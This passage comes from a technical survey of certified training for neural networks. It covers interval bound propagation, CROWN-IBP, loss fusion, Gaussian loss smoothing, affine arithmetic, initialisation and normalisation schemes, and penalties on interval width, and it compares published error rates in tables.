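The networks are small, usually with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. Compressing each MNIST image to 50 numbers leaves the network with fewer than 1,000 weights. The experiments with ImageNet photographs and large language models use a fixed, pretrained network to turn each input into a list of numbers, and only the small classifier on top has interval weights. The method is fast at this size. On MNIST, computing the bounds for 100 different numbers of replaced examples took about 2.6 seconds for a training run of 100 steps.

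### Keeping the weights in a safe box

A network that learns tasks in sequence often loses its ability to do the earlier ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) presents InterContiNet, which prevents this by giving each task a box of weights inside the previous task's box. Every set of weights in a box achieves a certain minimum accuracy on that task's training data, so later training can't push the accuracy below this level as long as the weights stay in the box.

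To train on a task, InterContiNet first moves the centres of the intervals by minimising the ordinary loss. It then fixes the centres, starts with the largest radii that fit into the previous box, and shrinks them by minimising the worst-case loss until enough training examples are certified. Training sets the width of the box directly instead of tracking every possible run, so the box doesn't widen by a factor of 1 + η per step.

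The intervals still widen from layer to layer, and faster than with exact weights. If a weight has centre W and radius ρ, and its input has centre μ and radius r, their product has a radius of

$$|W|\,r + \rho\,|\mu| + \rho\,r$$

The middle term creates width even when the input is exact. The last term raises a layer's width gain by as much as adding ρ to every absolute weight would. On CIFAR-10, the initial radius was 0.1, nearly seven times the mean absolute weight of a convolution with a fan-in of 1,152 under PyTorch's default initialization. At that radius, the layer's gain would be about 66 instead of 8.5.

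Wołczyk and colleagues note that the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss differ by orders of magnitude, so they tune separate learning rates for the centres and the radii. They train both using gradient descent without momentum. The CIFAR experiments use AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

| Dataset | Setting | Rate for centres | Rate for radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Task known | 1 | 100 |
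| MNIST | Task unknown, 2 outputs | 1 | 1,000 |
| MNIST | Task unknown, 10 outputs | 0.001 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Task known | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Task unknown, 2 outputs | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-10 | Task unknown, 10 outputs | 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | Task known | 0.001 | 100 |

The learning rates of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ in the convolutional network with intervals apply only to the radii, while the centres train at 0.1. AlexNet also works with a radius rate of 0.1 in another CIFAR-10 setting and 100 on CIFAR-100, so convolution alone can't explain the very small rates.

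The radii may not have changed at all at a learning rate of 10⁻²⁰. InterContiNet adjusts each radius through an auxiliary parameter, and moving this parameter by 1 would require gradients that add up to 10²⁰. Exploding bounds could produce such gradients, but the paper does not report gradient sizes. At this learning rate, the network reached 19.07% accuracy, about what it would get by remembering only one of the five tasks.

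Wołczyk and colleagues chose AlexNet because it works without batch normalisation, which uses running averages of the network's activations. Later tasks would change these averages unpredictably, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) later introduced *HINT*, in which a second network converts a short list of intervals for each task into intervals for the main network's weights. They write that training convolutional networks with intervals "presents significant challenges" and attribute many of these to the lack of a simple interval version of batch normalisation, though they do not test this explanation separately.

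For convolutional networks, HINT uses a shortcut that runs the main network only twice, once with every weight at its lower limit and once with every weight at its upper limit, and takes the range between the two outputs. This avoids the layer-by-layer widening, but the range can miss possible outputs. Suppose the output is w₂·ReLU(w₁x) with x = 1, w₁ in [0, 1] and w₂ in [−1, 0]. Both runs give 0, yet w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 give −1. Krukowski and colleagues prove that the shortcut's range always lies inside the full interval range, and that the two are equal if all the weight intervals are non-negative. For ordinary convolutional networks, low loss on the shortcut's outputs therefore does not guarantee low loss for every choice of weights within the intervals.

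With the shortcut, HINT can train an AlexNet with batch normalisation. When the task is known, it reaches 90.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.64% for InterContiNet, and 79.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.0%. The two methods differ in their normalisation, their bounds and how they generate the weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of avoiding wide intervals. HINT also starts each task with intervals of almost no width and widens them steadily over the first half of training.

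## Raising the perturbation radius gradually and using tighter bounds early

Certified training on input boxes, like HINT, widens its intervals gradually, with a radius that starts at zero and reaches its target only after many epochs. CROWN-IBP also replaces the IBP bounds on the output with tighter ones while the IBP bounds are loosest.

### The two schedules

During training, Gowal and colleagues raise the radius ε from zero to its target and lower κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, from 1 to 0.5. They consider the ε schedule necessary and more important than the κ schedule. At ε = 0 every interval is a single point, so the certified loss equals the ordinary loss and κ makes no difference.

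Raising ε gradually keeps the intervals much narrower at the start of training, because their widths are proportional to ε. With default weights, CNN-7's logit intervals are about 108,000 wide at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Gowal's schedule raises ε to its target over 50,000 steps, so at the first step ε is 1/50,000 of the target and the same weights give logit intervals only about 2.2 wide. At that width, a network that scores all ten classes equally has a certified loss of about 4.4, compared with an ordinary loss of 2.3.

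The intervals stay this narrow only if training lowers the gains as fast as the radius grows. If the weights didn't change, the intervals would be 216 wide after 100 steps. Keeping them at 2.2 requires the total gain to halve between steps 1 and 2, while the last halving can take from step 25,000 to step 50,000. Training therefore has the most difficulty keeping up with a linear ramp at the beginning. The 5,000 steps of ordinary training that come first don't solve this, because the ordinary loss does nothing to narrow the intervals.

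Later recipes, including that of Shi and colleagues, start more gently by increasing the radius exponentially at first and then linearly. In auto_LiRPA, a widely used software library for computing such bounds, the radius in the "exponential" part actually grows as the fourth power of the elapsed time. By default, this part lasts for the first quarter of the ramp and meets the linear part with the same slope. A tenth of the way through the ramp, the radius is at 0.2% of its target, compared with 10% under a fully linear ramp. In the CNN-7 calculation, the logit intervals would reach a width of 2.2 after about 1,600 steps and would take another 300 steps to double.

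The schedule for κ mainly sets the balance between ordinary and verified error. Zhang and colleagues found that its final value matters much more than its starting value. When they trained Gowal's large model with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lowering κ to 0.5 gave an ordinary error of 49.01% and a verified error of 72.68%. Lowering it to 0 gave 58.43% and 70.81%, so verified error fell by about two points while ordinary error rose by more than nine.

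Raising the radius gradually makes training long. Zhang and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs. They keep the radius at zero for the first 320 and raise it over the next 1,600, so only the last 1,280 use the full radius. A later recipe takes 2,000 epochs, including 900 for warm-up, and Shi and colleagues shortened the warm-up much further with a better initialisation.

A slower ramp does not always give a better network. On MNIST at small radii, Zhang and colleagues got lower verified errors from shorter ramps, which they attribute to less overfitting. One of their networks had a verified error of 0.01% on its training images and 5.63% on the test images at ε = 0.1.

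### How CROWN-IBP works

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to avoid the loose bounds at the start of IBP training. It combines IBP with CROWN, an earlier method that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs.

The computation starts with an ordinary IBP pass, which gives an interval [l, u] for the input z of every ReLU. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear within the box. An unstable one lies between two straight lines:

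$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The slope α of the lower line is 1 if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small.

A backward pass then bounds the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus another class's logit. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To find a lower bound, CROWN-IBP replaces each output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is linear in the outputs of the layer before, so the same substitution can continue down to the pixels. This gives a bound of the form a·x + b, whose minimum over the box around the image x₀ is

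$$m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}} = a\cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

CROWN-IBP multiplies the weight matrices together before it takes absolute values, so contributions can cancel.

In the earlier example with two hidden neurons, IBP could not prove that class A always beats class B. The difference B − A is z₁ − z₂, where z₁ comes from an unstable ReLU with the interval [−0.1, 0.3]. Its upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. The other ReLU is always on, so z₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Subtracting gives

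$$B - A \;\le\; -0.25\,x_1 - 1.75\,x_2 + 0.575$$

This is largest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals −0.05. The bound is negative, so the proof succeeds. IBP gave 0.1, and the true maximum is −0.1.

During training, CROWN-IBP mixes the two lower bounds on each margin:

$$m = (1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so training can combine the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds. The weight β on the CROWN-IBP bound normally falls from 1 to 0 while the radius rises, and the rest of training uses pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues found that in their large models, the CROWN-IBP bound was much tighter early in the ramp, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end because the network had learned weights that suit IBP.

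### Results and cost

This table shows the errors of the large model. For each method, it uses the κ schedule with the lowest verified error.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary error | IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, ordinary error | CROWN-IBP, verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
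| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP is better in every row, but on CIFAR-10 its advantage in verified error shrinks from nine points at 2/255 to just over one at 16/255. The 2/255 result also comes from a different setup, in which Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and used the CROWN-IBP bound for verification.

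At 8/255, CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 66.94%, compared with 73.52% for IBP without an additional adversarial training loss. Gowal and colleagues had reported 68.44% for IBP, but they told Zhang and colleagues that this figure required the additional loss.

CROWN-IBP also makes bad outcomes less common. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with κ falling to 0.5. The worst IBP network learned to classify images, with an ordinary error of 54.12%, but IBP could verify almost none of its answers, giving a verified error of 97.93%. The worst CROWN-IBP network had a verified error of 76.66%. With a faster ramp and no ordinary loss, some networks trained with plain IBP failed to converge.

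The full CROWN method runs a backward pass for every neuron in the network, which is far too slow for training large models. CROWN-IBP takes the intermediate intervals from IBP and runs backward passes only for the outputs. Training with CROWN-IBP takes 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. The large CIFAR-10 model took about 25 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 11 hours for IBP. On one MNIST network, IBP took 17 minutes, CROWN-IBP took 61 minutes, and the linear method by Wong and others took 45 hours.

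### Loss fusion

The computation in CROWN-IBP's backward pass grows with the number of classes, because each margin needs its own row of coefficients. This is practical for ten classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Kaidi Xu and others solved the problem in 2020 with loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each margin first.

Let dⱼ be the logit of class j minus that of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + Σ e^dⱼ). IBP provides an interval [lⱼ, uⱼ] for each dⱼ, and over that interval the exponential curve lies below the straight line between its ends:

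$$e^{d_j} \;\le\; e^{l_j} + \frac{e^{u_j}-e^{l_j}}{u_j-l_j}\,(d_j-l_j)$$

Adding up these lines for all the wrong classes gives one linear function of the logits, so the backward pass needs only one row of coefficients, however many classes there are. Because the logarithm is increasing, applying it to the resulting bound gives a valid upper bound on the loss.

The straight line approximates the exponential well only when the interval is narrow. The exponential is 1 at the midpoint of both [−1, 1] and [−10, 10], but the line's value there is about 1.5 for the first interval and about 11,000 for the second. Loss fusion therefore also benefits from a small starting radius. Xu and others used loss fusion to train on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on a downscaled version of ImageNet with 1,000.

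### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

CROWN-IBP usually returns to pure IBP because training with tighter bounds throughout tends to give worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five methods, training and verifying each network with the same method. They measured each method's tightness by counting the images it could certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network and summing the counts over a range of radii. This score differs from the tightness τ, but a higher score also means tighter bounds.

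DeepZ uses the same upper line as CROWN and a lower line parallel to it. hBox tracks linear relationships exactly through affine layers and stable ReLUs, but uses plain intervals for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP here refers to the version that keeps β at 1 throughout.

| Method | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
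| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

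Training with hBox gives worse networks than training with IBP, even though hBox's bounds are provably at least as tight as IBP's on every network. The best possible hBox network therefore certifies at least as many images as the best IBP network, so the optimiser must be failing to find good weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity.

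A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. For example, suppose the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w. When w is just below zero, CROWN chooses the lower line with slope 0 and finds a minimum output of 1, which is correct. When w is just above zero, it switches to the line with slope 1, and the bound drops to almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent can step over it and end up in a worse region. IBP gives the correct minimum of 1 on both sides.

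Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient and express the output bounds in terms of δ. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With DeepZ and CROWN, they are ratios of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) depends on δ and is applied at every ReLU layer. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the degree can reach 60,000. CROWN-IBP takes its slopes from IBP intervals, which lowers the maximum degree to about 20,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

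These degrees are worst-case limits, and a polynomial of high degree can still be almost straight over the distance of a training step. The yes-or-no labels also predict the order of the results poorly. CROWN-IBP did better than DeepZ in all six settings, even though it has looser bounds and both bad properties, while DeepZ has only one of those properties.

Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to separate the effect of jumps in the bounds from the effect of tightness. They loosened IBP on MNIST by adding a margin ω to both ends of every interval before each ReLU, then compared this with versions that add at most the same margin but change it in jumps as the bounds move. These versions are always tighter than the continuous one. The table gives the average certified accuracy over four runs.

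| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 80.0% | 45.4% |
| Few jumps | 85.8% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
| Very many jumps | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

A few jumps did no harm, and the tighter bounds outweighed them. Very many large jumps ruined training and left the network no more accurate than one that always predicts the same class. So discontinuity alone can make training fail, but its effect depends on the number and size of the jumps.

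Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter methods, but none of the modifications they tested did better than IBP. For example, giving CROWN's lower line a fixed slope of 1 for unstable neurons removes the switch but creates a new jump where a neuron turns off completely.

In 2021, Sungyoon Lee and others offered a related explanation based on the smoothness of the loss, which they measured by how much the loss varies along the optimiser's path. They found large differences between methods. To test the idea, they designed a training method with both tight bounds and a smoother loss. It performed reasonably well over a wide range of radii, whereas methods with only one of these properties did well over a narrower range. Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee's theory assumes a loss without jumps, so it cannot explain the results for hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

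Which method is tighter also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3 and measured a verified error of 10.68% with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN. This is partly because CROWN's lower line can go below 0, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For a neuron with the interval [−1, 1.1], the line goes down to −1, while IBP correctly uses 0. In a network whose weights barely cancel, this looseness can outweigh the advantage CROWN gets from exploiting cancellation.

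### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the problem, averaging the loss over nearby weights should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at each set of weights θ by its average under small random changes:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + e)\big]$$

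They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and has derivatives of every order, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. In the example with one weight, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a steep slope that gradient descent can follow. If the noise level σ is too low, bad minima remain, and if it is too high, the good ones are flattened.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE compares the losses from adding a random change to the original weights and from subtracting the same change, using 128 such pairs in their experiments. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster but can miss jumps. In the one-weight example, the slope of the bound is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so no average of these slopes reflects the drop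 at the jump.

The next table gives certified accuracies for a small three-layer convolutional network. The same slow, precise verifier checked every trained network, so the differences come from training.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
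| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But CROWN with PGPE beats IBP with ordinary gradients only at the two small radii, and at 8/255 CROWN does slightly worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, so PGPE's smoothing was not the only change.

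In a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the paradox is absent even without smoothing. IBP certified 45.36% of the test images, CROWN 53.16%, and CROWN with RGS 54.91%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main comparison only at large radii, so it does not contradict this result.

A small radius probably helps CROWN because it makes the jumps smaller. When CROWN switches its lower line, the neuron's lower limit jumps by half the width of its interval, and that width shrinks with the radius. A smaller radius also leaves fewer neurons unstable. This would also explain why keeping β at 1 worked well for Zhang and colleagues at a radius of 2/255.

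RGS only doubles the computation needed for training, but CROWN itself is still too computationally demanding for CNN-7. At 2/255, the best result Balauca and colleagues report with CROWN is 59.34%, from a widened five-layer network. This is higher than the 55.99% CNN-7 reaches when trained with plain IBP, but lower than the 63.24% it reaches with MTL-IBP. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues conclude that plain intervals are still the most effective bounds for training despite this work, and Kaulen and colleagues took the same view of IBP-based methods in 2026.

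### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

Interval specialists have other ways to prevent the wrapping effect, and Krukowski and colleagues adapt two of them to neural networks. One is affine arithmetic, which stores each neuron as a linear expression in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. For example, suppose one neuron is 1 + x + 2y and another is 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic bounds their sum by [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic cancels x and y first, which leaves 2 + z and the exact range [1, 3].

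Affine layers therefore don't widen the bounds beyond the true range. At an unstable ReLU, the method substitutes a linear approximation and adds a new variable to cover the error, so the expressions get longer as they pass through the network. In the example with two hidden neurons, Krukowski's version gives an upper bound of −0.0125 on B − A, which is enough for a proof but looser than the −0.05 from CROWN-IBP.

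Doubleton arithmetic describes a set of values as the sum of two transformed boxes. One box carries the original uncertainty through the linear maps, and the other collects the errors from nonlinear steps in a rotated coordinate system, similar to Lohner's method. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the widest hidden layer's width. Krukowski and colleagues found it unacceptably slow even for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Where they could run both doubleton and affine arithmetic, the bounds were nearly identical, so they recommend affine arithmetic.

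They tested both methods only on already trained networks. At moderate radii, IBP often gave the uninformative bounds of 0 and 1 for a class probability, while affine arithmetic still gave useful bounds. This advantage was smaller for networks trained with IBP at larger radii. Their implementation also accounts for rounding errors, as the 2018 verifier by Singh and colleagues already did, although they believe theirs is the first to do so.

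Affine arithmetic might not work as well for training. DeepZ uses the same idea and differs mainly in the line it chooses for unstable ReLUs. Jovanović and colleagues found that training with DeepZ gave lower certified accuracy than training with IBP in every setting they tested.

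## Initialisation, normalisation and penalties on interval width

Training with plain intervals usually produces better networks than training with tighter bounds, so some researchers keep the intervals and try to make them narrower. They penalise wide intervals in the loss, start from smaller weights, or normalise each layer's outputs. All of these methods still raise the perturbation radius gradually, but they can do so in fewer training steps.

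### A penalty on squared widths

Morawiecki and colleagues add the squared interval widths of every layer to the loss that Gowal and colleagues use:

$$L = \kappa\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{cert}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|u_k - l_k\|^2$$

Here $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper limits of the neurons in layer k. The certified loss depends only on the output intervals, so its gradient passes back through every later layer before it reaches an early one. The penalty also includes the interval widths of the early layers, so the weights in those layers get a more direct gradient towards narrower intervals.

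Such a penalty is easy to differentiate because IBP consists of the same operations as an ordinary forward pass. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also relies on this when it adds interval bounds to the training loss of networks that stand in for more complicated models.

Two experiments compare stability with and without the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, Gowal's large network, trained with plain IBP on Gowal's schedule, soon reached an ordinary error of about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs. With the penalty, verified error fell steadily. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Morawiecki and colleagues raised the radius 2.5 times faster than Gowal's schedule. A small network failed to converge with plain IBP but trained with the penalty.

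They also tracked the widths in the hidden layers. These widths settled when plain IBP trained successfully, but not in the failed MNIST run. That correlation alone would not show that wide intervals cause the failure. Better evidence is that adding the penalty, which acts directly on the widths, rescued both runs.

The final errors are less convincing. This table lists them for Gowal's three network sizes, except the small network on CIFAR-10. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

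| Dataset, radius and network | IBP, ordinary error | IBP, verified error | With penalty, ordinary error | With penalty, verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, medium | 18.88% | 100% | 49.29% | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 40.55% | 65.89% | 52.04% | 63.89% |
| SVHN, 8/255, small | 26.60% | 60.87% | 36.10% | 53.97% |
| SVHN, 8/255, medium | 36.58% | 55.95% | 21.55% | 54.32% |
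| SVHN, 8/255, large | 20.00% | 52.37% | 42.62% | 59.16% |
| MNIST, 0.4, small | 2.62% | 20.74% | 7.24% | 21.31% |
| MNIST, 0.4, medium | 1.66% | 17.50% | 1.91% | 16.53% |
| MNIST, 0.4, large | 1.66% | 15.01% | 1.62% | 15.58% |

The penalty lowered verified error in five of the eight rows and raised ordinary error in six. It stays at full strength until the end of training, which may restrict the weights too much once the intervals are no longer likely to explode. Morawiecki and colleagues instead suspect that keeping a schedule tuned for plain IBP caused the largest networks to overfit.

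Morawiecki and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result is also hard to believe. Their small network with two convolutional layers reached a verified error of 60.12% at 8/255, while the best configuration that Kaulen and colleagues published in 2026 reached 64.26% with a larger network and a much slower verifier. The scale of the radius may explain the difference. Morawiecki's group normalises each colour channel, and if they applied the radius of 8/255 after that step, it would be only about 2/255 on the usual scale. Their shorter peer-reviewed version of 2020 includes both stability experiments but omits the table of final errors.

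A penalty on squared interval widths makes large gradients even larger. In the six-layer chain with an output radius of 1,400, the squared width of the output has a slope about 11,000 times that of the certified loss, so plain gradient descent would need an even smaller learning rate. Adam and the small starting radius hide this problem. The penalty is also proportional to ε², so for the same weights it is only 1% of its full value when the radius is a tenth of its target. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights, which narrows the intervals without making the bounds tighter.

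### Starting weights with a gain of 1

Shi and colleagues combine three remedies: a new initialisation, batch normalisation in every layer, and two penalties that apply only during warm-up.

The initialisation sets each layer's width gain to 1. For a layer with fan-in n, the gain is n/2 times the mean absolute weight. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is √(2/π) σ, so the condition is

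$$\frac{n}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n} \approx \frac{2.51}{n}$$

The n is outside the square root. For a fan-in of 576, σ is 0.0044, compared with 0.059 under Kaiming Gaussian initialisation. In 100 random trials with the fan-ins of CNN-7, the measured gains were between 1.00 and 1.01.

Without batch normalisation, these weights would reduce the initial width of CNN-7's logit intervals at ε = 8/255 from 108,000 to about 0.13. The initial certified loss would be about 2.4, barely above the ordinary loss of 2.3.

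But this initialisation shrinks the ordinary signal to almost nothing. Each layer multiplies the signal's typical size by √(π/n), where n is the fan-in. This factor is 0.074 for a fan-in of 576 and 0.0098 for CNN-7's hidden layer. Between the first convolution and the hidden layer, the signal shrinks by a factor of about 6.9 million. Kaiming Gaussian weights keep the signal constant but widen the intervals by the same factor, so the intervals are equally wide relative to the signal under both schemes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the low output variance may harm training early in the warm-up, when certified training is still close to ordinary training.

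Each residual connection still doubles the widths, so Shi and colleagues propose dividing the sum by two before later layers use it. In a chain of residual connections, the copy that skips the next layer needs the same division. If only the weights that follow were halved, the intervals would still widen by a factor of 1.5 per connection. The full correction keeps the widths constant, but after ten connections it shrinks the copy that skipped every layer to 1/1,024 of its original size.

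### Batch normalisation from clean images

Batch normalisation can restore the faded signal. For a neuron's value h before the ReLU, it computes

$$h' = a\,\frac{h-m}{s} + b$$

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a batch, and a and b are learned. In a convolutional layer, all the positions in a channel share these numbers. Shi and colleagues calculate m and s from unperturbed images and apply the same formula to both ends of each interval. To IBP, normalisation is then just another affine step that multiplies the interval's width by |a|/s.

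Subtracting the mean helps prevent the dead neurons that IBP training favours. With b = 0, a channel's clean values average zero over the batch, so they can't all be negative. Training can still switch a channel off by learning a very negative b, but not through the weights alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation s also prevents training from narrowing the normalised intervals just by shrinking a layer's weights, because halving the weights halves both the interval widths and s. Training can still shrink a or the classifier's weights.

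Shi and colleagues measured the two effects separately for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using their initialisation and penalties throughout. "On" and "off" neurons are those that stay on or off over the whole input box for a given image.

| Normalisation | Neurons always on | Neurons always off | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37% | 90.57% | 69.91% |
| Subtract the mean only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 68.07% |
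| Divide by the standard deviation only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 65.58% |

Division reduced the share of inactive neurons slightly more than subtraction did. Shi and colleagues suggest that division makes the network easier to optimise, so training is less likely to lower the loss by switching neurons off.

A neuron that is off for one image may be on for another, so the 75.90% are not all useless. Mao and colleagues found that only 43% of neurons were on for a given clean image even in an ordinarily trained MNIST network. They also found that networks with more active neurons are not always better. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP but had higher ordinary and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP kept more neurons on than IBP did, even when IBP used all three remedies. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, every certified method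 they tested left few neurons active.

### How normalisation widens the intervals again

Normalisation also undoes much of the new initialisation. With a fan-in of 576 and normalised inputs, the small weights give an output with a standard deviation of about 0.074. Dividing by 0.074 returns the standard deviation to 1 but also widens the intervals by a factor of 13.5. This raises the gain from 1 to 13.5, the same as for Kaiming Gaussian weights.

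The measured widths confirm this. For CNN-7 with full normalisation, Shi and colleagues report a first-epoch log width ratio of 11.56 with their initialisation and 16.29 with the default. These correspond to width ratios of about 105,000 and 12 million, whereas the gain-1 weights without normalisation would give a ratio of about two.

The new initialisation still gave intervals 113 times narrower, which is more than the starting weights can explain. If normalisation cancelled the weight scale exactly, the estimates for the two schemes would be 6.9 and 10.3 million, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. The rest probably comes from training during that first epoch. Adam's steps of 0.0005 are large compared with the gain-1 weights, so learned weights soon replace the random ones. Learned weights can respond to patterns that many images share, which produces a stronger signal for the same total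 absolute weight and so narrower intervals after normalisation. The larger default weights take longer to lose their random part. A few epochs later, the logarithms were 11.24 and 11.90, so the difference had shrunk to a factor of 1.9.

### Which statistics to use

Researchers disagree about which images to use when computing m and s. According to Kaulen and colleagues, some groups use only clean images, while the group that developed MTL-IBP uses adversarial images for the IBP bounds. Nobody has established whether the choice makes a decisive difference.

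*SHIELD* (2025), a method for learning tasks in sequence, takes the mean and variance over the lower and upper limits together. If the interval centres have variance v and the squared radii average q, the combined variance is v + q. With a = 1, the typical radius after normalisation is √(q/(v + q)), which cannot exceed 1. This rule prevents wide intervals from exploding, but it shrinks the centres by the same factor, so the intervals are no narrower relative to the signal.

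Errors in implementing batch normalisation can also matter. Mao and colleagues found that some code splits a large batch into parts to save memory and normalises each part with its own statistics, which are less reliable than those of the full batch. Other code uses running averages when it searches for adversarial images but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss, so the two losses belong to slightly different networks. Mao's group uses the full current batch's statistics for both losses. Their networks mostly reach higher certified accuracy than earlier ones, but the group also tuned the other settings, so the results do not isolate the effect of this correction.

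### Penalties during warm-up

Shi and colleagues measure a layer's widths relative to those of the input. Let Δ₀ be the average interval width of the input, Δᵢ the average width before the ReLU in layer i, and m now the number of hidden layers. With a tolerance t, their first penalty is

$$L_{\text{width}} = \frac{1}{t\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(t - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

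They set t to 0.5, so a layer adds to the penalty only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. Unlike the squared-width penalty from Morawiecki's group, this one can't exceed 1. It also depends on a ratio of widths, so it doesn't shrink when ε is small.

However, the penalty has almost no effect on intervals that are already very wide. If a layer's intervals are four times as wide as the input's, narrowing them by 1% lowers that layer's term in the sum by about 0.0025. If they are 100,000 times as wide, narrowing them by 1% lowers it by only 0.0000001. The penalty therefore acts mostly on the early layers at first, and narrowing their intervals also narrows those in later layers. This may be why the penalty works better with an initialisation that keeps the widths in the range where it has an effect. Shi and colleagues observed that the penalty fell faster in the early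 epochs when they used both.

It also depends on batch normalisation to keep the signal variance stable. Otherwise, training could satisfy the penalty just by making all the outputs small, a weakness the squared penalty also has.

The other penalty counteracts the preference for inactive neurons. For each layer, let c be the centre of a neuron's interval. The ratio p compares the total of c over the neurons that are always on with the total of −c over those that are always off. The ratio q makes the same comparison for the squared distances of c from the layer's average. The penalty is

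$$L_{\text{balance}} = \frac{1}{t\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t-\min(p_i,\tfrac{1}{p_i})\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t-\min(q_i,\tfrac{1}{q_i})\big)\Big]$$

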